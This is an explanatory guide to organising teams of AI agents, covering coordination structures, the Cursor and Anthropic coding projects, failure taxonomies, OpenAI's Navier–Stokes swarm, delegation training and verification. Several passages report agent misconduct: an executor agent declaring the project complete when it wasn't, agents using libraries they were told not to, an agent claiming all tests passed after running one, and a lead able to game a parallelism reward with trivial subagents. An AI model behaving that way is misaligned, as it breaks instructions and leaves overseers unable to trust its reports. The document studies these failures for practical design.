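| Lead and subagents | The lead sends briefs and receives summaries | Research on separate questions | Subagents duplicate work, or everyone waits for the lead |
| Pipeline | Each agent passes its result to the next | A fixed series of stages, such as writing, translating and checking | An early mistake reaches the end unnoticed |
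| Peers with a shared board | All agents post to one place and read from it | Searches in which one agent's discovery helps the rest | Reading takes up more and more time, and nobody takes on the hard tasks |
| Planners and workers | Goals pass down through layers of planners, and reports pass back up | Large software projects | Two planners settle the same question differently |
| Independent attempts with a selector | The agents do not communicate, and a selector compares their results | Problems whose answers are easy to check | The selector picks the wrong attempt |

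A pipeline can make weak evidence look strong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline for estimating a probability in which the later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. Each agent should therefore pass on its evidence along with its conclusion. In another case in the paper, agents critiqued one another as peers, and a correct minority view disappeared under the pressure to agree.

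A shared board saves agents from sending the same message many times, but they still have to read what the others post. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), a study from Meta, lists three reasons why large teams do badly. Each agent has more to read as the group grows, good work gets lost among work of unknown quality, and one failed agent can hold up the others. According to the study, earlier systems with a shared board solved only the last problem. The study's own system, ScaleMAS, also uses a shared medium, but it kept improving as the team grew, up to 128 agents.

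A team that communicates should have to beat independent attempts, which need no coordination. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. The organisation's main advantage in this comparison was speed. Across 12 benchmarks, it scored about the same on average as eight independent attempts with a selector, but by the researchers' calculation it needed only a little over half the time. A single agent that used as many tokens also came close to the organisation's score, but took about three times as long.

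The weak point of independent attempts is choosing between them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a test of ten leading agents in which extra attempts did not reliably help because the agents could not tell which attempt had succeeded. Choosing is much easier when the selector can run a program's tests or a proof checker than when it has to compare essays.

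A lead agent can also finish too soon. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, leads routinely submitted their final work before the other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. A script that waits for every report prevents this, but one stuck subagent can then hold up the whole job.

Agents' job titles seem to matter less than they did in the role-playing teams of 2023. Intent now lets the model decide whether to use specialists. David Cramer, co-founder of the software company Sentry, recommends skipping role play, according to Wroblewski's notes. Sentry uses one agent with one set of instructions for nearly everything.

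### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's research system from June 2025 is a well-documented example of a lead agent with subagents. As in the car-seat comparison, the lead planned the work, briefed the subagents and combined their findings. Each subagent began with short, broad searches, judged the results and narrowed its next search. After the lead had written the report, a separate citation agent compared it with the documents and attached sources to the claims.

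The lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model. The 90.2% gain mentioned earlier was over a single agent running Opus 4. One task in that test was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The work is easy to divide by company, and a single agent that searched the companies one at a time failed to find the answer.

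The team also had far more tokens, since such systems typically used about 15 times as many as a chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% therefore reflects both the structure and the extra tokens. Anthropic gives no result for a single agent with the same number of tokens.

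The early agents started too many subagents, repeated one another's searches, and distracted one another with constant updates. Human testers noticed that they also chose websites designed to rank high in search results over better sources such as academic papers. Anthropic added advice on judging sources to the agents' instructions, which helped. But the lead agent still could not redirect a subagent that was already working, and one slow search could block the whole system.

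### Two large coding projects

A large program is harder to divide than a research question because all its parts have to work together. Cursor and Anthropic each tried dividing one among agents early in 2026 and published what went wrong. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor's agents built a web browser, and Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Anthropic's agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run.

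| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | Hundreds, possibly thousands | 16 |
| Running time | About a week | Two weeks |
| Cost | No dollar figure published | Just under $20,000 |
| Code | Over 1 million lines | About 100,000 lines |
| Who assigned the work | Layers of planners | Nobody, since each agent chose its own next task |

The number of agents in the browser project is uncertain. Lin mentions several hundred at the peak of most runs, while *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), a write-up of an interview about the browser, mentions thousands working in parallel.

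### How Cursor's structure changed

Cursor first gave all its agents equal status and one shared file, which they used to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no other agent could write to it at the same time. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or wrote to the file without it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then dropped the locks and rejected any change based on an outdated version of the file. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks, and none took on the difficult ones.

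Next, Cursor gave the agents separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the problems, but every round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change until the round was over. So Cursor merged planning into the executor and removed the judge. The executor now had to plan, assign, review and merge all at once, and it began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and announce that the project was complete when it wasn't.

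In the final version of Cursor's system, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code, and sends its planner a note on what it did, any concerns, and where it departed from the instructions. Cursor also removed an "integrator" agent that checked and merged all the workers' work, because hundreds of them were waiting for it.

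Cursor also had to accept some mistakes. When it required every change to be free of errors, one typing mistake could stop the project, because many agents tried to fix it and overwrote one another's work. Allowing a small, steady number of errors kept the work moving, though such a project needs a clean-up before release. At its peak, the system saved about 1,000 changes an hour.

The browser worked, but it had serious defects. Its first architecture could not grow into a full browser, and the agents used some outside libraries despite instructions to build it from scratch. Lin blames both problems on the instructions, and a later run with an explicit list of forbidden libraries fixed the library problem. In *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Software Improvement Group, a firm that assesses code, rated the browser's more than 3 million lines 1.3 out of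 5 for ease of maintenance, which put it in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment, not a product.

Cursor's browser project annoyed one developer enough to try the same thing with a single agent. The developer and the agent took three days and 20,000 lines of code to build a browser that displays ordinary web pages (Willison, 2026, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*). It probably does less than Cursor's, but it is hard to believe it does 50 or 150 times less, so lines of code are a poor measure of what a team has achieved.

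### How 16 agents built a compiler

Carlini's 16 agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with no internet access and no lead agent. Each picked the next obvious task, worked on its own copy of the code, merged the result and started again in a new session with an empty context window. Together they ran nearly 2,000 sessions.

The arrangement worked well while hundreds of tests were failing for separate reasons, since each agent could work on a different test. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. That was one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

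Carlini solved this by changing the test to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to be in that selection. Agents with different selections could then look for different bugs at the same time, a division of work that messaging alone would not have produced.

Most of Carlini's effort went into such tests, because unsupervised agents will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it is the wrong one. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from merging such changes. A few agents also had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or keeping the documentation up to date.

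The finished compiler can build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the test suites. But it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on a PC, because the agents could not make their own code small enough. Its tools for the final steps of building a program were still unreliable, some projects would not compile, and its output was less efficient than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the repairs often broke something else. Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

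### Sharing files without collisions

Agents with separate context windows have to keep their common knowledge outside them, for example in a specification file that states what the finished product must do. Agents can search and update the file as they work, and a new agent can read it without having seen any earlier conversation. A task list records who is working on what. Each agent edits its own copy of the code, and software such as Git merges the copies. If two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to decide which version to keep.

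Carlini's agents used locks successfully, although Cursor's had failed with them. One likely reason is that Cursor's agents all competed for one file, whereas Carlini's created a small separate file for each task they claimed. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the later claim and that agent had to choose another, so the rule held even if an agent forgot it.

Cursor returned to the problem of collisions in July. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compares an old and a new version of its swarm on the same job, which was to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual alone. The new version included several changes to how the agents shared their work:

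- **Design decisions:** planners make these themselves and record them in shared documents, so that two planners don't settle the same question in different ways.
- **Conflicts:** a neutral agent resolves them, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.
- **Oversized files:** workers can flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks changes to it while another agent splits it up.
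- **Lessons learned:** the agents maintain a short guide, which every new agent receives when it starts.

Over two hours with the model Grok 4.5, the old swarm saved 68,000 changes and the new one only about a seventieth of that number. The old swarm probably wasted most of its effort, because it also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. By then it passed 80% of a set of tests that the agents had never seen, and it later passed them all. In a pair of runs with other models, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

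Better coordination therefore made the swarm look less busy while it got more done. Cursor was testing its own product. It also changed many things at once, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.

The planners did not need to run on the same model as the workers. The cheapest of the four new runs used Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own cheaper model, for the workers, and cost $1,339. The most expensive used GPT-5.5 for everything and cost $10,565. All four eventually passed every test.

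### What coordination costs as the team grows

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, November 2026) measured how token use changed with team size when teams of 1 to 32 agents wrote eight small web applications. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, but the average per agent fell until teams had about eight agents, then rose.

This does not mean that eight is the best size for a team, because the measure leaves out both the quality of the work and the time it takes. An average like this can fall even if the extra agents contribute nothing. Suppose the planning uses F tokens whatever the size of the team, each agent adds *a* tokens, and communication adds *b* tokens times the square of the number of agents. The average per agent is then

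T(n)/n = F/n + a + bn

Overhead per agent falls at first because more agents share the fixed work of planning, then rises because of communication. It is lowest at n = √(F/b), where n is the number of agents, F is the fixed planning overhead, and b is how much each additional agent adds to every agent's communication overhead. The formula doesn't measure whether the application works.

Wu and colleagues also built a team in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator, and tested it on five applications. It completed 84% of the required functions on average, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, but used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long. In a separate comparison, it completed 85.7% to Claude Code's 82.0% and took about a third longer. The reported token counts for the two were similar, but they are doubtful because one entry for Claude Code lists 1,174 tokens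 for more than 1,000 lines of working code, barely one per line.

Zarov and colleagues measured something more useful to a person running a team, namely the share of working time that agents spend on coordination. On long jobs it rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. Whether that is a lot depends on who talks to whom. Suppose each line of communication takes up a share *c* of an agent's time. If all *n* agents talk to one another, each has n − 1 lines to maintain, so coordination takes up

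c(n − 1)

of its time. If each agent reports to only one superior, the whole team has n − 1 lines. Each line occupies two agents, so the average share is

2c(n − 1)/n

which always stays below 2c. A chief executive with one specialist makes a team of two, and the measured 12% gives c = 0.12. For a team of nine, the first formula then predicts 96% and the second 21%. The measured 30% is much closer to the second, which fits a team that has arranged itself into a hierarchy.

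Among teams of similar size, those that coordinated very little or very heavily scored below average. The best large teams spent about 15 to 20% of their time coordinating. Zarov and colleagues had trained their model for this kind of teamwork, and two other models each scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks with the same set-up.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

When a team produces a bad result, the cause can be sought in the trace, the log of everything its agents wrote and did. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) list 14 kinds of failure to look for. They developed the list by reading 150 traces closely, then had a language model label more than 1,600 traces from seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Human experts who applied the list independently reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected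 by chance.

The table groups the failures as Cemri and colleagues do, with their share of all failures found. The example traces and remedies are illustrations.

| Group | Failures | What a user might see in the trace | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Ignoring the task's requirements; ignoring the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | A subagent runs the same search for the fourth time | Rewrite the brief, especially the stopping rule |
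| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against its own reasoning | A subagent reports a recall, but the lead writes that there were none | State what each agent must pass on, and to whom |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly | An agent writes that all tests passed, but the log shows that it ran only one | Run the tests automatically, outside the agents |

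Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that the three most common failures in multi-agent systems were an agent repeating steps (15.7%), acting against its own reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%). All three can happen to an agent working alone, so a team can fail for reasons unrelated to how its agents work together. The percentages are out of date because the systems ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, but the list is still useful for working out what went wrong.

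Later work suggests that verification deserves particular attention. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same list to compare successful and failed runs of agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, wrong checks appeared in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones, the largest gap for any failure on the list. The problem persists with newer models. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agents sometimes repeated a calculation but never went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim.

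The list also misses less visible failures, because it comes from benchmark tasks that visibly failed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes failures in a system in everyday use that set off no alarm and did not visibly spoil any task. People discovered them hours to months later. A user who opens the trace only after a bad result will miss these, so reading a few traces from runs that seem to have gone well is worthwhile.

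A fault found in a trace may not have caused the bad result. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, half of the successful investigations also contained a wrong check. Some of the methods reviewed in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) therefore change one step and replay the run to see whether the outcome changes. A user can do much the same by correcting the suspect brief or handoff and restarting the team from that point.

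## Letting the agents organise themselves

A person can give agents a goal and a way to communicate, then let them organise themselves. Cursor's early experiment with this went badly because agents of equal status avoided the difficult tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI gave about 10,000 agents only a little more structure, and they solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### The Navier–Stokes run

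The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and weather forecasters use them every day. Mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the work. OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It set a new internal model, considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the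 flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

OpenAI had also given the agents some easier questions, including whether the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, can break down in the same way. Nearly 100 agents answered that question in about 50 hours. That result led OpenAI to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution to build on. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights for a new round of prompts. It also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.

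The winning group had about 10,000 agents. It found the answer on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. The answer was that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can form a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

The credit is disputed because the rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to concern two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were working on a similar breakthrough. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* raises the question of whether OpenAI's models could have used data from their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. It also says it is unlikely,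 but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

### What one agent did

The Navier–Stokes effort took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. Divided among 10,000 agents, that is an average of roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages each.

| | Whole effort | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 130 billion | 13 million |
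| Messages sent | 2.7 million | 270 |
| Tokens written for each message sent | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Time between messages, if the agent ran for all 88 hours | | About 20 minutes |

The averages are approximate because the totals may include groups other than the winning one, and the agents that OpenAI moved from other problems did not spend all 88 hours on this one.

Even so, the agents clearly spent most of their effort on their own work. If a typical message had 500 tokens, messages made up only about 1% of what the agents wrote. The agents also can't all have read every message, because at that length the 2.7 million messages come to 1.35 billion tokens, about 100 times as much as an average agent wrote in the whole run. Most messages must each have gone to only a small part of the group.

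OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. These estimates leave out the cost of the text that the agents read, which was the main extra expense in Vals AI's teams.

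### How much organising was left to people

Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, had expected that people would have to organise agents as carefully as they would build a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), Mollick concludes from the run that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do".

The argument rests on what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, the observation that better learning and more computing power keep overtaking elaborate rules written by people. For example, people used to write prompts that led a model through a task one step at a time, until newer models became better at planning the steps themselves. Mollick expects the same to happen to organisation charts. He calls OpenAI's structure "remarkably thin" because the company did little more than form the groups, redirect them once and have Codex share their most promising findings.

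That is very little structure for 10,000 agents, but the few decisions people made were important. They chose the problems and had different groups work on opposite answers. They recognised the value of the Euler result, moved the agents, and arranged for ideas to be shared between groups that could not communicate with each other. The agents organised the work inside each group, while people did much the same job as the root planner in Cursor's system.

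Mollick also tried this on a small scale by asking Codex to brainstorm ideas for an article. On the Ultra setting, Codex started three agents. When Mollick outlined three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen. He had to specify very little, but thirteen agents are not necessarily more useful than three.

Other recent evidence is less favourable to self-organisation. In Vals AI's October tests, the lead agents decided for themselves how to divide each web application, and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort chose a plan that took more than twice as long as a single agent. Mollick's claim also applies only to agents that work for one person. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026), published two months later, calls AI a "single-player technology" and describes companies where a few people direct many agents very productively but nobody knows how to coordinate them with everyone else.

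### How much credit the swarm deserves

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, is much less impressed by swarms than most commentators are. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes parallel agents as a way to get more thinking done in less time. Models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so it helps to have many agents think at once. Brown calls this "less efficient" than one long line of thought, because no single agent has all the context.

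Later in the interview, Brown says that the multi-agent system does not deserve even 10% of the credit for the proof (Chinese translation by 林, 2026, *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品*). Brown attributes OpenAI's success to a very strong general model that could keep working for a long time, and says that swarms get too much attention because they are new and striking.

The 10% is a judgment, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. The proof depended on the model, which might have found one without the swarm, though much more slowly. OpenAI has not tried the problem with a single agent. Brown says that one such run would be only one data point, and that a thorough comparison of 1,000 agents with 10,000 would cost too much.

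The Euler result supports Brown's view. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. That is less than 1% of the 880,000 agent-hours that 10,000 agents could have put in over 88 hours. A fairly small team with the new model was enough to solve a major problem, and its solution then helped the larger team.

Under Ord's rule with λ at one half, *n* agents work √*n* times as fast as one agent and use √*n* times as many tokens, so four agents work twice as fast and use twice as many tokens. OpenAI's published measurements, which stop at about 16 agents, match this estimate for four agents on some tasks, and 16 agents followed a similar pattern with slightly lower efficiency. Brown calls the speedup slightly less than linear, which seems generous because a linear speedup from four agents would be fourfold.

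If that rule held up to 10,000 agents, the swarm would have been 100 times as fast as a single agent and 100 times as expensive. One agent would have taken 8,800 hours, or about a year, and cost $65,000 instead of $6.5 million. Nobody has tested the rule at anything like this size, and a single agent might have got stuck and never found the proof. Still, if the rule holds, a swarm's owner is paying for speed. A year's wait for a mathematical proof might be acceptable unless a rival is close to publishing.

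### Training a model to delegate

The agents could organise themselves partly because OpenAI had trained them to work together. Brown contrasts this with the usual arrangement, where a lead agent splits the job and subagents report back. A subagent that does not understand its task then has to stop and ask the lead, or guess. OpenAI instead gives its agents a few basic tools. Any agent can message another at any time, and the message goes straight into the recipient's context window.

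With these tools, the agents formed hierarchies that even included something like middle managers, although nobody had prescribed them. Brown's explanation, in 林's translation, is that OpenAI gave the models some initial guidance on sensible communication, and that the models had learned about human organisations from their training text and practised in settings where several agents had to cooperate. Agents trained to be so cooperative may also help one another do the wrong thing.

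The clearest published example of such training is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many jobs, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that scored well. The lead agent's score has three parts:

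R = r(task) + a × r(parallel) + b × r(finish)

Here r(task) depends on how well the job turned out, r(parallel) rewards finishing faster than a single agent would, and r(finish) rewards the lead when all the subagents it started complete their work. The weights *a* and *b* set how much the two bonuses count.

The bonuses are needed because a lead that has never delegated will be bad at it. Its first teams will probably do worse than it would have done alone, so if only the result were rewarded, it might learn never to delegate. A bonus for working in parallel keeps it delegating until it improves.

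But the bonus can also teach the lead to start pointless subagents. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the lead can earn up to 0.3 for working in parallel. On a hard job that it nearly always fails, the 0.3 is almost the only reward it can get. If the bonus simply counted subagents, the lead could earn it by giving trivial tasks to twenty of them.

A bonus for real speedup is harder to exploit as long as running time is counted along the critical path, which means adding the lead's own steps to those of its slowest subagent at each stage of the job. Suppose one agent would need 60 steps. The table compares two ways for a lead to divide the work among five subagents, with 5 steps for planning and 4 for combining the results.

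| | Even division | Uneven division |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for each subagent | 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 51, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Total steps by all agents | 64 | 64 |
| Steps on the critical path | 5 + 11 + 4 = 20 | 5 + 51 + 4 = 60 |
| Speedup over one agent | 3 | 1 |

Both leads started five subagents, but only the one that divided the work evenly made the job faster. Adding twenty more subagents with trivial tasks would not help either lead finish sooner.

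The finish bonus discourages a lead from starting subagents and abandoning them, but not from giving them trivial tasks, which are the easiest to finish. Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero during training, so that by the end only the result of the job counts. None of the three terms penalises the lead for using tokens, so a team that gets the right answer scores the same however many it uses. Moonshot has not published enough about its data and experiments for others to reproduce the training.

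Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that this kind of training would replace the carefully written prompts that most teams of agents then relied on. Its example was Anthropic's research system, with its fixed roles and set numbers of subagents. Epoch AI expected better training to make such instructions unnecessary, as it had with "let's think step by step", a phrase that people once added to prompts. It argued that agents that can see the task should decide how many agents to start and how to divide the work, because a designer cannot foresee every job.

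Much of this has come true, since Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's recent models learn to coordinate in training. Epoch AI also expected large gains on at least some tasks, but the evidence for them is mixed. The team of agents that Zarov and colleagues trained was faster than eight independent attempts but scored about the same. Epoch AI noted that large gains are limited to jobs whose parts need little shared context. It believed that most economically valuable work is of this kind, but called the share an open question.

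### More speed or more ability?

A swarm that only works faster than a single agent is still useful, but it is much more useful if it can also solve problems that no single agent could solve, however long it worked. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mainly add speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. Naam, a futurist, is mainly arguing against forecasts in which millions of AI researchers rapidly build ever better AI.

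For agents that work separately, simple probability supports Naam. If one agent solves a problem with probability *p*, then *n* independent agents solve it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each agent independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 agents succeeds is about 63%. Adding another 100 agents raises that only to 87%, and if each agent's chance is zero, adding more agents won't help.

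Naam's main evidence is two charts that compare measured gains from parallel agents with those forecasters assume. The first goes up to 100 agents and the second to a billion. Both scale each curve by its gain from one to ten agents, so a method that gained two percentage points looks the same at ten agents as one that gained forty. The charts therefore show the shapes of the curves but not the size of the gains.

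The extrapolation to a billion agents also depends heavily on which formula is fitted to the data. The table shows two invented curves in Naam's units. In one, every tenfold increase in agents raises ability by the same amount. In the other, ability grows as the number of agents raised to the power of 0.2.

| Agents | Equal gain for each tenfold increase | 0.2th power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
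| 100 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 106 |

Noisy measurements of up to 100 agents might not distinguish the two curves, yet at a billion agents the curves differ by a factor of nearly 12. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than one would like. The charts are reasonable evidence against assuming that a hundred agents are far more capable than ten, but weak evidence about a billion.

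The best evidence against Naam appeared a month before the essay. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents without fixed roles shared their findings through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a communicating team solved as many as a group of independent agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams also reliably solved some tasks that no single agent could. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved at most 8% of the puzzles in any arrangement.

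Park and colleagues also had four agents shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits as far as they could. The communicating team got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160 and the best known human solution was 2,461. In a puzzle about packing shapes tightly, the team scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best independent agent and a previous record of 0.894.

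An invented example shows how communication can make a group of agents more capable. Suppose a proof needs three ideas, one after another, and an agent has a 10% chance of finding the next idea each day. A single agent has a 0.1% chance of finding all three within three days. With 100 agents working independently, the chance that at least one finds all three in that time is about 10%. If the 100 agents share each idea as soon as someone finds it, they can all build on it the next day, and they will almost certainly finish within three days.

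This works only if the agents can recognise a good idea. Otherwise they may all build on the same mistake, which independent agents would not share. Park and colleagues found that independent agents could do better when there was no clear measure of progress or when there was too little computing power.

Some ideas also can't be found until others have been, however many agents are looking. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates swarms on random task graphs whose later steps generally take longer. It scores each run on both the share of steps completed and the best result found. A swarm can complete many more steps without finding a better result, which helps someone who needs 300 files checked but not someone who needs one excellent result, such as a proof.

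Whether Naam's limits last depends partly on how well future agents learn to work together. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this as a separate quantity in forecasts of AI research, the rate at which better technology raises the limit on useful parallel work. The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, is unsure how much the argument matters while models are improving so quickly. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis. This supports Smith's point, though it doesn't refute Naam's claim about copies of existing models.

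So Naam is probably right about agents that work separately, but probably too pessimistic about agents that share findings on problems with clear feedback. The Navier–Stokes run is not conclusive evidence either way, because nobody knows what one agent would have achieved with more time.

### Which jobs to hand over

Mathematics suits a self-organising swarm unusually well because the goal is exact, a proof checker can test the answer with little effort, and a failed attempt does no harm. In another translation of the interview, 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown adds that progress in mathematics is limited almost entirely by thinking, whereas AI research has to wait for experiments, many of which must run one after another. Brown considers web research even easier to do in parallel than mathematics, but suspects that 10,000 agents would be little help in writing a novel.

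Few users have a problem like Navier–Stokes, and for most jobs it makes sense to leave some decisions to the agents and keep others.

| Job | What a person should decide | What the agents can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | The exact statement and the budget | Approaches, roles and number of agents |
| Making a program faster | The tests it must still pass and how to measure speed | Which changes to try and who tries them |
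| Comparing five car seats | The years to cover and the format of the table | How many subagents to start and where each one searches |
| Writing the museum guide | One entry per agent, the template and the spellings | How to research each painting |
| Checking 300 files | A script that sends every file to an agent | How to examine each file |
| Answering customers | Who may promise refunds and who approves them | The wording of the drafts |

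The museum guide needs a designed team because the agents have no test for which of two entries is better. If they exchanged drafts freely, they might only make all the entries sound alike. The 300 files need a script because one missed file could spoil the result. The customer-service team needs fixed roles because a refund promised by mistake is hard to take back.

When a job has a cheap and reliable test, users should check whether a designed team does better than one the agents organise themselves. They can give the lead agent the goal, the test and a spending limit, let it choose the number of agents, and then run the same job with the designed team. If the results are equally good, the arrangement that costs less to run and maintain is the better choice.

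## Having one agent check another's work

OpenAI could be confident in its swarm's answer on Navier–Stokes because Lean had checked every step of the proof. Most jobs have nothing like Lean, so teams often rely on a verifier, an agent that checks another agent's result. When Google's researchers compared team structures, agents with nobody to catch their mistakes amplified errors the most. But a verifier is usually a language model too, and it may overlook whatever the worker overlooked.

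An agent checking another's work can stop a bad result or send it back, but to do this reliably it needs something the worker lacked, such as a test to run, a source to open or better knowledge of the subject. It also helps if checking the work is easier than doing it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), language models solved problems from nine benchmarks and checked one another's solutions. Checking helped more in mathematics and in logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in. It helped less with factual questions, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't tell whether another model has it right.

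The car-seat comparison involves both easy and hard checks. A verifier can confirm a recall in a subagent's report just by opening the regulator's notice, but it has to repeat most of the search to confirm that the report hasn't missed one.

### Kinds of check, from strong to weak

| Kind of check | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker, or tests that run | A verdict that does not depend on a model's opinion | A proof of the wrong statement, or a fault that no test covers |
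| Comparison with sources | Evidence from outside the conversation | Errors in the source, and facts the worker left out |
| A verifier with a fresh context | A reading without the worker's reasoning in view | Mistakes the verifier's model would have made itself |
| A vote among several attempts | Protection against random slips | Mistakes that most attempts share |
| Debate | A chance for agents to correct one another | Shared mistakes, and correct minority views that the others talk down |
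| An agent reviewing its own work | A cheap second look | Most of what it missed the first time |

Tests and sources are well ahead of the other checking methods because they bring in evidence from outside the models. The ranking of the other methods is less firm. Voting works only if the answers are short enough to compare, and the measured advantage of reviewing in a fresh context over self-review is small.

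Even a strong check can confirm the wrong thing. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to make sure that statement is the one they meant. Carlini's compiler project had the same weakness, because the agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined.

A verifier can also look at the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a case where an agent had correctly rearranged 21 files and a judge could inspect the result. The judge also received a false message that an expert had found the work unsuccessful. It confirmed that all 21 files had moved, but marked a requirement as unmet based on a reading it called "debatable", and scored the run 45%. A verifier should therefore not see anyone else's conclusions.

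### What one verifier does to 100 results

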